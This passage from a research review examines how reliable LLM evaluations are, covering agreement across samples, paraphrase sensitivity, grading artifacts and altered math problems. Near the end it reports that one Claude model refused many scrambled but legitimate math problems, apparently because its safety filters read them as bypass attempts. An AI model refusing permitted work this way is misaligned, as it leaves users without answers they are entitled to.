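| AMC | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.59 | 31% → 6% | 31% → 5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.61 → 0.74 | 47% → 34% | 39% → 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.77 | 21% → 15% | 19% → 11% |

Even with reasoning off, the models' wrong answers to MMLU-Pro questions matched about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random picks among the nine wrong options.

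Reasoning might raise the index simply because it leaves only the hardest questions for the model to get wrong, and mistakes on those might match more in either mode. To account for this, Althoubi repeated the comparison on questions where both modes gave at least two wrong answers. Nine of the ten comparisons had enough of these questions, and the index rose by a similar amount in all nine. Several individual increases are uncertain, and the large jump on AMC comes from very few questions, so the evidence is mainly that the index rose every time. Althoubi also reports that reasoning roughly halved the number of distinct answers on the mathematics benchmarks. This is weaker evidence, because a model that makes fewer mistakes will produce fewer distinct answers anyway.

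More concentrated errors should make voting less useful, but the fall in at-risk questions (right-hand columns) should have the opposite effect. Among at-risk questions with at least one right sample, the vote was right 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. This difference is in the expected direction but may be due to chance. Reasoning models therefore have fewer questions on which a wrong answer can win, but their remaining errors are harder to spot from disagreement.

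Althoubi proposes that this concentration explains why Bahuguna's rule failed. It cannot be the whole explanation, because neither model in Bahuguna's study has a reasoning mode. The Qwen3 models are fairly small and date from 2025, so larger reasoning models may behave differently.

### Where the repeated errors come from

The simplest explanation for a wrong consensus is that the model has a fixed preference for one wrong answer to the question. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested how much of the agreement such a preference can explain. They worked with runs, each a set of samples on one question.

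1. They set aside a run in which the vote was wrong.
2. From the other runs on the same question, they estimated the probability of the right answer and of each wrong answer.
3. They simulated independent votes with those probabilities and kept the simulated runs in which the vote was wrong.
4. They divided the average agreement in the simulated runs by the average agreement in the real ones.

If agreement averages 0.72 in the simulated runs and 0.80 in the real ones, the fixed preference accounts for 90% of the agreement in the real runs. In the GPT-4.1 data that Ding released, it accounted for 81% to 93% of agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. Zhang, Tang and colleagues then used a fixed procedure to collect their own samples from five open-weight Qwen and Gemma models, and the fixed preference accounted for essentially all the agreement on both benchmarks.

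The shortfall in the GPT-4.1 data may come from the course members' different prompts, which could have changed the preferred answer from one run to the next. Letting preferences vary between runs in the simulation more than accounted for the shortfall on AIME. But the two sets of models also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't establish the cause. The open-weight result is what one would expect if repeated samples on one prompt are close to independent draws from the same answer distribution. No extra mechanism is needed to explain why the samples agree, but the result doesn't show why the distribution favours a wrong answer.

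Option position is one source of such preferences. Ding shuffled the options on 48 GPQA questions and sampled GPT-4.1 and mini 50 times on each version. Mini's voting accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%. If a model chose by content alone, the same option should win the vote wherever it appeared, but this happened on only 35% of questions for mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models also chose option D about 15% of the time, whatever it contained, when an even spread would be 25%. The drops in accuracy are uncertain with so few questions, but some of the agreement on multiple-choice questions evidently reflects where an option appears. Position can't explain high-agreement errors on AIME, which has no options, or the rise in matching errors that Althoubi found on open-ended mathematics.

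**Shared misconceptions** are another possible explanation. If an error comes from a common misunderstanding or a misleading question, different models should make the same error. Ding looked at questions that both GPT-4.1 and a Claude model got wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option as GPT-4.1 on 10 of 15 such questions, and Sonnet did so on 10 of 14. Given how often each model picks each letter, they would match by chance on about a third. Opus matched on 6 of 12, which could be chance.

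*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same answer, especially if both models were accurate overall. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

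Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. GPT-4.1 and the three Claude models all missed the same six of the 46 GPQA questions given to every model in Ding's comparison. On one of the six, the keyed answer is B and every model answered D. Faulty keys could also help explain why accurate models share more of their errors, because faulty questions account for a larger share of the "errors" of a model that gets nearly everything right. A count of questions that two models both get wrong is weaker evidence still, since the same questions may be hard for both. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared consistent errors on financial questions 3.5 times as often as they would if their mistakes were independent, which fits either explanation.

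Whatever their source, shared errors limit the value of asking a second model. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two models that judge whether claims are true. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

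Two models that each accept 20% of false claims would both accept 4% of them if their errors were independent. They would both accept 9.8% if their errors had a correlation of 0.36, and 8.2% if the correlation were 0.26. Gorbett and colleagues measured these correlations for pairs from the same family and from different families, respectively, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activations. They measured joint error rates of 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another type of classifier, pairs from different families did slightly worse. A more accurate second model may therefore help more than one from a different company.

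Post-training may make a model's preferences stronger than its knowledge justifies. A base model learns only to predict text, and developers then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that learning to predict text tends to keep agreement in line with accuracy. Suppose a base model gives its leading answer 70% of the time on a group of questions, but that answer is right on only 60% of them. The model would predict better if it gave those answers less probability, so training should make that correction if it is easy to learn. Rewarding preferred answers does not create the same pressure.

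Their experiments took 50 samples per question and covered models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models, including the small ones, were well calibrated when they answered directly, while many of the post-trained models were overconfident. The closest comparison used three versions of Mistral-7B, a model from 2023. The base version and one further trained to imitate example answers were fairly well calibrated. The third version, which was also trained with direct preference optimization, a method that uses pairs of better and worse answers, was much less well calibrated. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) likewise found good calibration in the base version of Llama 2, another 2023 model, when considering each wording of a question separately.

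Ding suggests that post-training may explain GPT-4.1's excess agreement, but had no base version to compare it with. Post-training also can't be the only cause, because Althoubi changed how concentrated the errors were just by switching reasoning on. Writing out steps doesn't always increase agreement, either. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models using chain-of-thought on mathematics were underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was nearly always right, but it won by a smaller margin than its accuracy would justify. The effect of reasoning therefore probably depends on how developers trained the model to use it.

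### What agreement can still do

Agreement can still be a useful signal even if it is imperfect. All twelve of Ding's correlations were positive. In Zhang and colleagues' test on financial questions, which also varied the inputs, answers with low consistency had about eight times the odds of being wrong. Althoubi found that agreement separated right from wrong answers well on MATH-500. With reasoning on, the AUROC was 0.92 for Qwen3-8B and 0.94 for Qwen3-32B; with reasoning off, it was 0.95 and 0.96.

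Multiple-choice tests can also make agreement look worse than it is, because some right answers are lucky guesses. Althoubi derives a limit by assuming that a model knows a fraction K of the answers and guesses the rest at random. If c is the chance of a lucky guess, its accuracy is a = K + (1 − K)c. A perfect confidence score could rank every known answer above every wrong one, but it could not tell lucky guesses from unlucky ones. The highest possible AUROC is therefore

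K/a + ½(1 − K)c/a.

Gemma-3-12B, a small Google model, was right on 38.6% of the GPQA answers that the grader could read. With c = 0.25, this implies that it knew only 18% of the answers and guessed more than half of the ones it got right. Agreement's AUROC therefore could not exceed 0.735, so its low score of 0.605 partly reflects how little the model knew.

Agreement is also a sensible guide to when to stop sampling. Ding simulated a rule that stops once the samples show a clear consensus. It used 19.8 samples on average instead of 50, and the votes were wrong just as often, about 60% of the time. The rule can use fewer samples even when most of the answers are wrong, because it only has to identify the answer that a full vote would return.

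Using agreement to choose between models worked less well. Ding simulated a system that started with a cheaper GPT-4.1 model and passed low-agreement GPQA questions to a larger one. Its best accuracy was 36%, compared with 34% for passing on questions at random and 40% for using GPT-4.1 mini on every question. The low-agreement questions were harder, but the full-size model that received them was more consistent than mini without being more accurate.

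## Rewording a question without changing its meaning

The second premise is that a right answer stays right when the question is reworded but keeps its meaning. In tests with paraphrases, average accuracy usually moves by only a few percentage points, but answers to individual questions change much more often than one would expect from the averages.

### Variation within and between wordings

Suppose an evaluator writes several paraphrases of a question, picks one at random and takes one sample. Let Y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let p_w be the probability of a right answer under wording w. The law of total variance splits the variance of Y into two parts:

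Var(Y) = E_w[p_w(1 − p_w)] + Var_w(p_w).

The first term is the variance between samples of the same wording, averaged over wordings. The second is the variance in accuracy across wordings. Sampling a single prompt many times estimates p_w(1 − p_w) for that prompt but provides no information about the second term.

A model might always answer seven of a question's ten wordings correctly and always give the same wrong answer to the other three. Its answers to each wording would agree 100% of the time, but its accuracy across the wordings would be 70%. An evaluator who picks one wording at random and samples it a thousand times has a 70% chance of concluding that the model always gets the question right and a 30% chance of concluding that it never does. The table compares this question with two others that have almost the same average accuracy.

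| Accuracy on the ten wordings | Average accuracy | Variance within wordings | Variance between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on seven, 0% on three | 70% | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% on seven, 20% on three | 69% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 70% on all ten | 70% | 0.21 | 0 |

If accuracy is 70% on each of ten wordings, repeatedly sampling any one of them reveals the model's uncertainty, and a majority vote corrects the errors. If accuracy is instead 100% on seven wordings and zero on the other three, a vote within one wording changes nothing, but a vote across all ten still returns the right answer.

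A system that never varies on a fixed prompt can be less dependable than a noisy one. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) simulates AI judges that score responses, and computes the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between the responses. One simulated judge always gave a response the same score under a fixed instruction, but its scores shifted when the instruction was reworded. Its share was 0.865, compared with 0.916 for a judge with some random noise but no sensitivity to wording. These figures depend on the simulation's settings. Repeating a single instruction would not have revealed the first judge's weakness, however many times it was done.

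Across a whole benchmark, differences in question difficulty add a third source of variance. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates the variance due to questions, wordings and repeated runs. Many experiments measure only two of these. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates differences between questions from sampling noise, but uses a single prompt for each question. Studies that take one sample per wording cannot separate the effect of the wording from sampling noise. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that such studies may overstate how much the wording matters.

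### Thirteen models on reworded questions

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on paraphrases of questions from four benchmarks: SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, which test factual knowledge, and GSM8K and MATH-500, which test mathematics. Four of the models were from OpenAI, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, and the other nine were open-weight Llama and Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

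1. GPT-4.1 mini rewrote each question, following an instruction such as to reorder the clauses, use synonyms or adopt a more formal tone.
2. A filter removed paraphrases that shared at least 80% of their words with the original.
3. GPT-4.1 mini judged whether each remaining paraphrase asked for exactly the same thing.
4. A separate, smaller language model checked that the original and the paraphrase each implied the other.

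Five people then reviewed about 1,250 pairs of questions. Their judgments matched the automatic process 92% of the time on GSM8K and 95% to 98% on the other benchmarks. GSM8K questions ended up with about eight paraphrases each.

Each model answered every wording once, with deterministic decoding, so random sampling could not cause differences between answers. In the mathematics questions, equivalent forms such as 0.25 and 1/4 counted as the same answer. Four of the 13 models also judged the responses to the factual questions, labelling each one correct, incorrect or not attempted. A label counted only if at least three judges agreed on it.

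Average accuracy across the wordings was mostly within 5 points of accuracy on the original wording, and the largest change was 7.3 points. The labels of individual questions were less stable. These are the results for GPT-4.1:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy, all wordings | Original label differs from majority label | Wordings have conflicting labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
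| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 89.7% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 90.5% | 4.9% | 7.7% |

The second-to-last column shows the percentage of questions for which most paraphrases get a different label from the original. The last column shows the percentage for which at least one wording gets a different label from the rest. The highest values across all models and benchmarks were 23% and just over 47%, respectively, both from Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in the study. GPT-4.1 was much more consistent, with its most common label covering an average of about 93% of a question's wordings on TruthfulQA and 95% on GSM8K.

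### How changes cancel out

A model's average score can stay the same while many of its answers change, because some go from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 had usable results for 405 questions. From the flip rates that Faghih and colleagues report, we calculate that about 18 questions were right in the original wording but wrong by majority across the paraphrases, and about 13 went the other way. Correctness therefore changed on about 31 questions, or 8%, while the score fell by only 1.2 points.

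For Qwen3-1.7B, the gains and losses cancelled exactly. It scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA both on the original wording and by majority across the paraphrases, but 23% of the labels changed. About 22 of the 385 questions went from right to wrong and another 22 from wrong to right. The other 45 or so changed between a wrong answer and no attempt at an answer. The share of changed labels on the factual benchmarks therefore overstates how often correctness changed, by about a factor of two for this model.

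*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) found a similar pattern in four AI models that answer questions about images of tissue samples. Paraphrasing the questions had no detectable effect on any model's accuracy, but it changed 8% to 23% of their answers. This instability matters to a hospital even if average accuracy stays the same, because a patient's diagnosis could depend on how someone phrased the question.

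Some robustness measures can't detect a change when rewording makes some wrong answers right and an equal number of right answers wrong. Rabanser and colleagues measure an AI agent's robustness to paraphrase as its accuracy on reworded instructions divided by its accuracy on the original ones, capped at 1. Qwen3-1.7B would score 1 on TruthfulQA by this measure if we used its majority answers. *RoParQ* (2025) avoids this problem by computing the spread of accuracy across three wordings of each question before averaging over the questions.

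### Right on any wording, on average or on all of them

Faghih and colleagues summarise each model with three kinds of accuracy:

- **Any:** the share of questions that the model gets right on at least one wording.
- **Average:** its mean accuracy over all the wordings.
- **All:** the share of questions that it gets right on every wording.

The question with seven right wordings out of ten scores 1 on the first measure, 0.7 on the second and 0 on the third. On TruthfulQA, the differences were large even for the better models:

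| Model | Original wording | Any | Average | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20.4% | 43.1% | 21.3% | 8.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.3% | 69.0% | 51.0% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.2% | 75.5% | 61.3% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 85.7% | 73.7% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 81.8% | 87.6% | 80.3% | 69.8% |

GPT-4.1 got 76.3% of the questions right in their original wording, but only 58.5% right in every wording. So for nearly a quarter of the questions it originally got right, it got at least one paraphrase wrong. The gap between getting a question right in any wording and in all wordings was smaller for Qwen3-32B with reasoning than without it, although the two rows cover somewhat different questions. But on SimpleQA, reasoning raised the same model's share of changed majority labels from 15.0% to 20.5%.

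The gap also depends on how many paraphrases the evaluator uses. Adding a paraphrase can never lower the "any" figure or raise the "all" figure, so these figures are hard to compare between studies that use different numbers of paraphrases.

Faghih and colleagues treat "any" as a measure of what the model knows but can't reliably retrieve. They argue that a model is very unlikely to produce a correct free-form answer by luck. This is convincing for a question about an obscure date, but less so for a question with only a few plausible answers, because each rewording gives the model another chance to guess right.

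Another test examined whether models could recover this knowledge by writing their own paraphrases of a SimpleQA question before answering it. Six of seven models gave more correct answers, but GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly answered more often. Its correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% of questions, while its incorrect ones rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. GPT-4.1's improvement is more convincing because its correct answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8% while its incorrect ones barely changed.

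### Effects on scores and rankings

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks. They tested 34 models, whose average accuracy ranged from 24% to 87%. On average, a model changed its answer at least once across the six wordings for 15% to 30% of questions, depending on the benchmark. Rewording may not matter much for finding out which model is better, which is what most people who read a benchmark want to know.

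To see how this affected scores, they built 1,000 versions of each benchmark by picking one wording of each question at random. Most models scored higher on the original benchmark than on the reworded versions. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the original score was above the typical range for reworded versions for 28 of the 34 models, within it for five and below it for one. These ranges are narrow because each score averages over thousands of questions, so a score above the range means the drop is real but not necessarily large. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was above 0.9 on every benchmark.

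Rankings may be less stable among similar models. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found that a single type of change to the prompts altered the order of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. But most of the changes were typos, stray characters or extra text rather than paraphrases, and a swap between two nearly tied models counts as a changed order. Lunardi and colleagues' models were so far apart in performance that even much larger effects from paraphrasing would have left most of the ranking intact.

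Memorization may be one reason models do better on the original wordings. If a benchmark was in the training data, a model may have learned the answer together with the exact question. Lunardi and colleagues found that more models lost accuracy under rewording on older benchmarks, which fits this explanation, but with only six benchmarks the trend was not statistically significant. Faghih and colleagues found that almost every model got some questions wrong in the original wording but right in a paraphrase, which memorization can't explain.

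Consistency across paraphrases doesn't guarantee accuracy. In Lunardi and colleagues' study, the correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.79 among models with more than 15 billion parameters, but −0.51 among smaller models. The researchers don't fully explain this difference, but their accuracy figures suggest one reason. Four of the weakest models had the same scores as one another on all six benchmarks, between 22% and 27%, as would happen if they all chose the same option number every time. A model that did this would be perfectly consistent under any rewording.

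### Did the paraphrases change the questions?

If a paraphrase drops a number or makes a condition ambiguous, a different answer may be reasonable. Faghih and colleagues checked for this more carefully than most, but some faulty paraphrases may have passed their check. On GSM8K, the human reviewers disagreed with the automatic process on 7.6% of pairs. If all of these pairs contained paraphrases that had changed the question, and they were spread randomly among the questions, roughly half of the sets would contain at least one faulty paraphrase, since each question had about eight. In principle, this could explain all of GPT-4.1's conflicting labels on GSM8K, which affected only 15% of sets.

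The accuracy figures are also a sign that some paraphrases may be faulty. Average accuracy on GSM8K fell for all 13 models, by between 3.3 and 6.4 points, and it fell about as much for GPT-4.1 mini as for Qwen3-0.6B. If sensitivity to wording were the only cause, we would expect the weaker models to lose more. A small share of unanswerable paraphrases would lower every model's accuracy by a similar amount. A few bad paraphrases can't outvote the rest, and the accuracy of GPT-4.1's majority answers fell by less than 1 point.

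When Faghih and colleagues kept only the GSM8K paraphrases that GPT-5 also judged equivalent, agreement with the human reviewers rose to about 98%. The share of questions with a changed majority label fell from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1. It hardly changed for weaker models, going from 12.7% to 12.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 17.7% to 18.8% for Qwen3-0.6B. Faulty paraphrases may therefore explain a third to a half of the changes for the strongest models on this benchmark, but very little of the weaker models' instability.

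AI-written paraphrases could also make models look more stable than they are. Romanou and colleagues point out that a model may rewrite a question in more standard language, which could make it easier to answer. Real users make mistakes, leave things out and write in their own dialects, and GPT-4o mini's paraphrases probably include little of that.

### Is prompt sensitivity an artifact of grading?

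Alternatively, the model's answer may stay the same but the grading software may fail to recognise it. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that this explains much of the sensitivity in earlier studies. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions and the answer format but not the questions.

The researchers first graded the answers with the rigid methods that many earlier studies had used, such as searching the response for a fixed pattern or comparing the probabilities the model assigned to each option. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another AI model judged whether each response matched the correct answer, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. Rankings of the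 four open-weight models also became much more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On the MATH benchmark, where the original grading software already recognised equivalent expressions, results varied little between templates with either method.

This is strong evidence that some of the dramatic swings in older studies were grading errors, but it is less informative about individual questions. Hua and colleagues had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, using one model per benchmark. Only 73% of the questions had the same verdict under all 12 templates, and for Gemma 2 on GPQA Diamond the figure was 52%. They interpret these results as showing that templates have minimal impact, but the verdict changed at least once on more than a quarter of the questions.

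The two sides of this dispute disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Hua and colleagues show that average accuracy is stable when the grading is good. Faghih and colleagues also found fairly stable averages, along with changes on individual questions. Rigid matching is unlikely to explain most of those changes, because their grading accepted equivalent numbers and differently worded facts.

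### Near-ties under deterministic decoding

The most serious objection is that deterministic decoding can make a small change in a model's answer distribution look like a complete reversal. Suppose a model has a 52% chance of giving the right answer to one wording of a question and a 48% chance with another. A decoder that always returns the more likely answer would be right on the first wording and wrong on the second.

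Sampling the first wording repeatedly would have shown that the answer was unstable, with agreement of only about 0.52. Rewording would provide evidence against using agreement as a measure of confidence if it changed an answer with agreement close to 1, but not if it changed an answer with agreement this low. Deterministic tests can't distinguish the two cases.

*Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) argues that any variation left under greedy decoding is structural, because there is no sampling noise. Greedy decoding does rule out random draws as the cause, but it leaves any near-tie between answers in place, so a very small structural change may be enough to reverse the answer.

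In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) recommend comparing the probabilities of answers instead of counting changed answers. A count misses a drop in an answer's probability from 95% to 85%, but includes a much smaller shift if it crosses the halfway point. When they paraphrased one sentence in each of 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, changed 14.1% of its answers. It changed 14.9% when they changed the patient's gender instead, so a researcher who tested only gender could easily have mistaken general sensitivity to wording for gender bias.

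Some of these changes would probably have happened without any rewording. On the spatial task mentioned earlier, two answers from GPT-5 differed 6.3% of the time when the prompts were identical and 14.3% when they were equivalent but not identical. That suggests a little under half of the disagreement between equivalent prompts was ordinary sampling variation. The proportion could be very different for other tasks and models, but this example shows why a flip rate needs to be compared with how often answers change when the same prompt is repeated.

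For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, Romanou and colleagues attributed over 25% of the variance in correctness to changes in the prompt. For most open-weight models, the share was about half. They ran each prompt only once, so they describe these figures as upper bounds that include any sampling noise.

### Does accuracy collapse?

Paraphrasing has a limited effect on average accuracy. The largest average change that Faghih and colleagues found was 7.3 points, for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Romanou and colleagues tried three styles of paraphrase on six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded the worst result for each model. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.4 points on average and none of the six open-weight models lost more than 1.2, but GPT-5 lost 5.7. GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning and might have done better at its usual settings. When the researchers surrounded the prompt with stray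 characters, which isn't paraphrasing, some of the models lost more than 10 points and one lost over 20.

Under deterministic decoding, a model can answer a question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in most others, and the average over a benchmark would not show this.

Results for models released in 2026 are scarce. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, to label work tasks as exposed to automation or not. On a sample of 1,000 tasks, three rewordings of the instructions left 84% to 89% of the labels unchanged. On a finer scale, most disagreements were between neighbouring levels, so many of the changed labels may have been borderline cases. The test had no answer key and reworded the instructions rather than the tasks.

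Stronger models seem to answer more consistently when a question is reworded. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) asked models rephrased yes-or-no questions and found that strong ones, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, answered nearly all "yes" or nearly all "no", while Llama 3.1 was closer to an even split. On questions about values, which have no answer key, *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) found that people gave the same answer across paraphrases about 85% of the time, while eight of the nine models tested did so 100% of the time. Since a model can be more consistent than a person under rewording, this consistency is weak evidence of understanding.

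### The missing experiment

A direct test of the second premise would measure how often rewording a question changes an answer with high agreement. No published study appears to report this. *Just rephrase it!* (2024) used agreement across ten rephrasings as a confidence score, and *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) compared repeated sampling, paraphrasing and added context for the same purpose, but neither reports how often high-agreement answers changed. Kelly and colleagues took six samples on each of four related prompts, but the correct answer could differ between prompts.

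The experiment would not be difficult. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) describes a suitable design for AI systems that rate text. The design pairs every item with every prompt and runs each combination several times. For questions with known answers, the experiment could work as follows.

1. Write ten wordings of each question, and have people check that they all ask for the same thing.
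2. Take 20 samples of each wording.
3. Select the questions on which agreement is at least 0.9 for the original wording.
4. Count how often the most common answer changes under the other nine wordings.
5. Take a second set of 20 samples of the original wording, and count how often the most common answer changes there. This is the rate that sampling noise alone would produce.

With 500 questions, this would take 110,000 samples per model. Ding's audit used 265,000 in total.

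Ding's test of shuffled options is the closest substitute for a paraphrase test, because reordering the options preserves a question's meaning. Shuffling changed GPT-4.1's winning option on 44% of the 48 questions. In the main audit, its agreement was below 0.8 in only 23% of cases on the same benchmark. If that share also held for these 48 questions, at least 21% of them would have had high agreement and still changed, which is more than a quarter of the high-agreement questions. The sample is small, and the rate for ordinary paraphrases could be much lower, because a preference for certain option positions can't affect open-ended questions.

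## Changed numbers, objects and layouts, and success on every run

The third premise is that a skill carries over to close variants of a task and to new domains. On close variants, the strongest models now do well on any single attempt, but noticeably worse when they must solve every variant on every attempt. Weaker models can lose a lot of accuracy when the numbers or the layout change. An influential early study took such losses as a sign that models can't really reason, but later work found more ordinary causes for some of them.

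### Telling a method from a memory

Suppose two models answer 25 in all 50 samples of the problem about Henry's 60-mile trip. One subtracts both distances from the total, and the other memorised the answer in training. Both have P(25 | x) = 1, so more samples would not distinguish them. If the trip is changed to 80 miles, the first model gives 45, while the second will probably repeat 25 or guess. A paraphrase distinguishes them less reliably because the answer is still 25, and the second model can recall it if it recognises the story.

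A model might also have memorised a procedure rather than an answer. It could have learned to subtract the two smaller numbers from the largest whenever a story mentions a trip with stops. This works for a trip of any length, so changing the numbers won't expose it. But suppose the problem gives the 25 miles between the stops and asks for the length of the whole trip. The answer is 20 + 25 + 15 = 60, but the memorised procedure gives 25 − 20 − 15 = −10. An evaluation has to change the structure of the problem as well as its numbers to detect a memorised procedure.

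Failures on variants are harder to interpret than successes. The variant may need harder arithmetic or use a format the model handles badly, in which case a failure doesn't show that the model had memorised the original.

### GSM-Symbolic and its re-evaluation

In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues built GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that varies the names and numbers in GSM8K questions. They turned 100 questions into templates and made 50 variants of each, 5,000 in total. The 25 models they tested consistently did worse on the variants than on the originals. The researchers took this as a sign that the models lacked genuine reasoning ability.

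Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of those models, all of them open-weight and under 30 billion parameters. Their main concern was that 50 variants of one question are not 50 independent pieces of evidence, because a hard template produces hard variants. For each model, they therefore fitted

log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁V + u_t,

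where P is the probability of a right answer, V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant, and u_t allows each template t to have its own difficulty. If β₁ is below zero, the model does worse on variants than on originals from the same templates. To find out how uncertain β₁ was, they refitted the equation 2,000 times, each time drawing 100 templates at random with replacement.

Only eight of the 20 models had a statistically significant variant effect. With a 5% threshold, about one model in 20 would reach significance by chance, so eight is far more than chance would explain, though some could be false positives. The test could easily have missed a real 4-point drop in the other 12, because each model answered only 100 originals, and at 80% accuracy the original score alone has a standard error of up to 4 points. The re-evaluation therefore removes the evidence that nearly every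 model got worse, but it doesn't establish that these 12 were unaffected.

Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, which contradicts the original study. The share of numbers below a given size differed by up to 12 percentage points between the two sets. Larger numbers could make every model look worse on the variants, even if none had memorised anything. The researchers measured number size by adding up the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers written as digits in a question. Henry's problem, with 60, 20 and 15, scores 4.3, and would score 7.3 if each number were ten times larger. Larger numbers predicted more errors for four of the eight affected models. Once the equation included number size, the variant effect was no longer significant for four of the eight.

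The researchers then tried four formats for the worked examples in the prompt to look for other possible causes. Two used ordinary language, and one of these listed the known quantities under a separate heading. The other two asked for Python code, so that an interpreter did the arithmetic.

| Model | New formats in which a variant effect remained | Suggested cause |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Plain language without headings | Losing track of which number belongs to which object |
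| Phi-2 | Both language formats, neither code format | Arithmetic with large numbers |
| Phi-3.5-mini | One code format, barely significant | None given |
| Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B | None | Patterns learned in training |
| Llama-3-8B | None | Difficulty following a new format while solving the problem |
| Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B | None | Partly superficial pattern matching, or sensitivity to format |

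Some of these diagnoses rest on thin evidence, and Długosz and colleagues acknowledge that all of them are hypotheses. They chose the eight models because the effect was significant in the first test, so it would probably lose significance for a few of them in any repeat test. Llama-3-8B often gave no answer in the new language formats, which explains its low accuracy there but not why it had done worse on variants in the original format. For Phi-2, an effect remained in the format with headings even after the adjustment for number size, so arithmetic may not be the whole explanation.

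Długosz and colleagues argue that arithmetic errors should not count as failures of reasoning. That is reasonable when testing whether a model understands how to set up a problem. But the third premise is broader, because a user who asks about a 1,260-mile trip gets a wrong answer whether the model's error is in arithmetic or reasoning. A model that sets up the calculation correctly but can't multiply large numbers has a general method that works over a narrower range than the model's score on the original problems suggests.

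### The same problem in a scrambled layout

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, avoided the problem of harder arithmetic by leaving the numbers and answers alone and changing only how the text looks. They applied 13 transformations to the problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions:

- Three change the words, by inserting "not not" before terms, by swapping terms for their opposites and defining the swap, or by wrapping terms in meaningless symbols.
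- Three mix in a second problem, line by line, word by word or character by character.
- Three reverse the order of the sentences, of the words, or of the characters within each word.
- Four write the text onto a grid, for example in a zigzag or around the edge of a rectangle.

Each transformation is reversible, and the prompt explained the rule when the model needed it to recover the original text. The researchers took eight samples per problem from three proprietary models and 16 from five open-weight ones.

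Average accuracy across the transformations fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B, a small Nvidia model. Claude 4.6 Opus fell by 52%, mainly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suggest that its safety filters misclassified scrambled text as an attempt to bypass them. The refusals are a failure for anyone who needs an answer, but they are weak evidence about Claude's mathematical ability.

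Small differences in layout could change accuracy a great deal. When the text ran across a grid from left to right and then back from right to left, Gemini got 99% of the 2024 problems right and Qwen3 got 16%. When the same text ran down one column and up the next, Gemini's accuracy fell to 65% and Qwen3's to about 1%.

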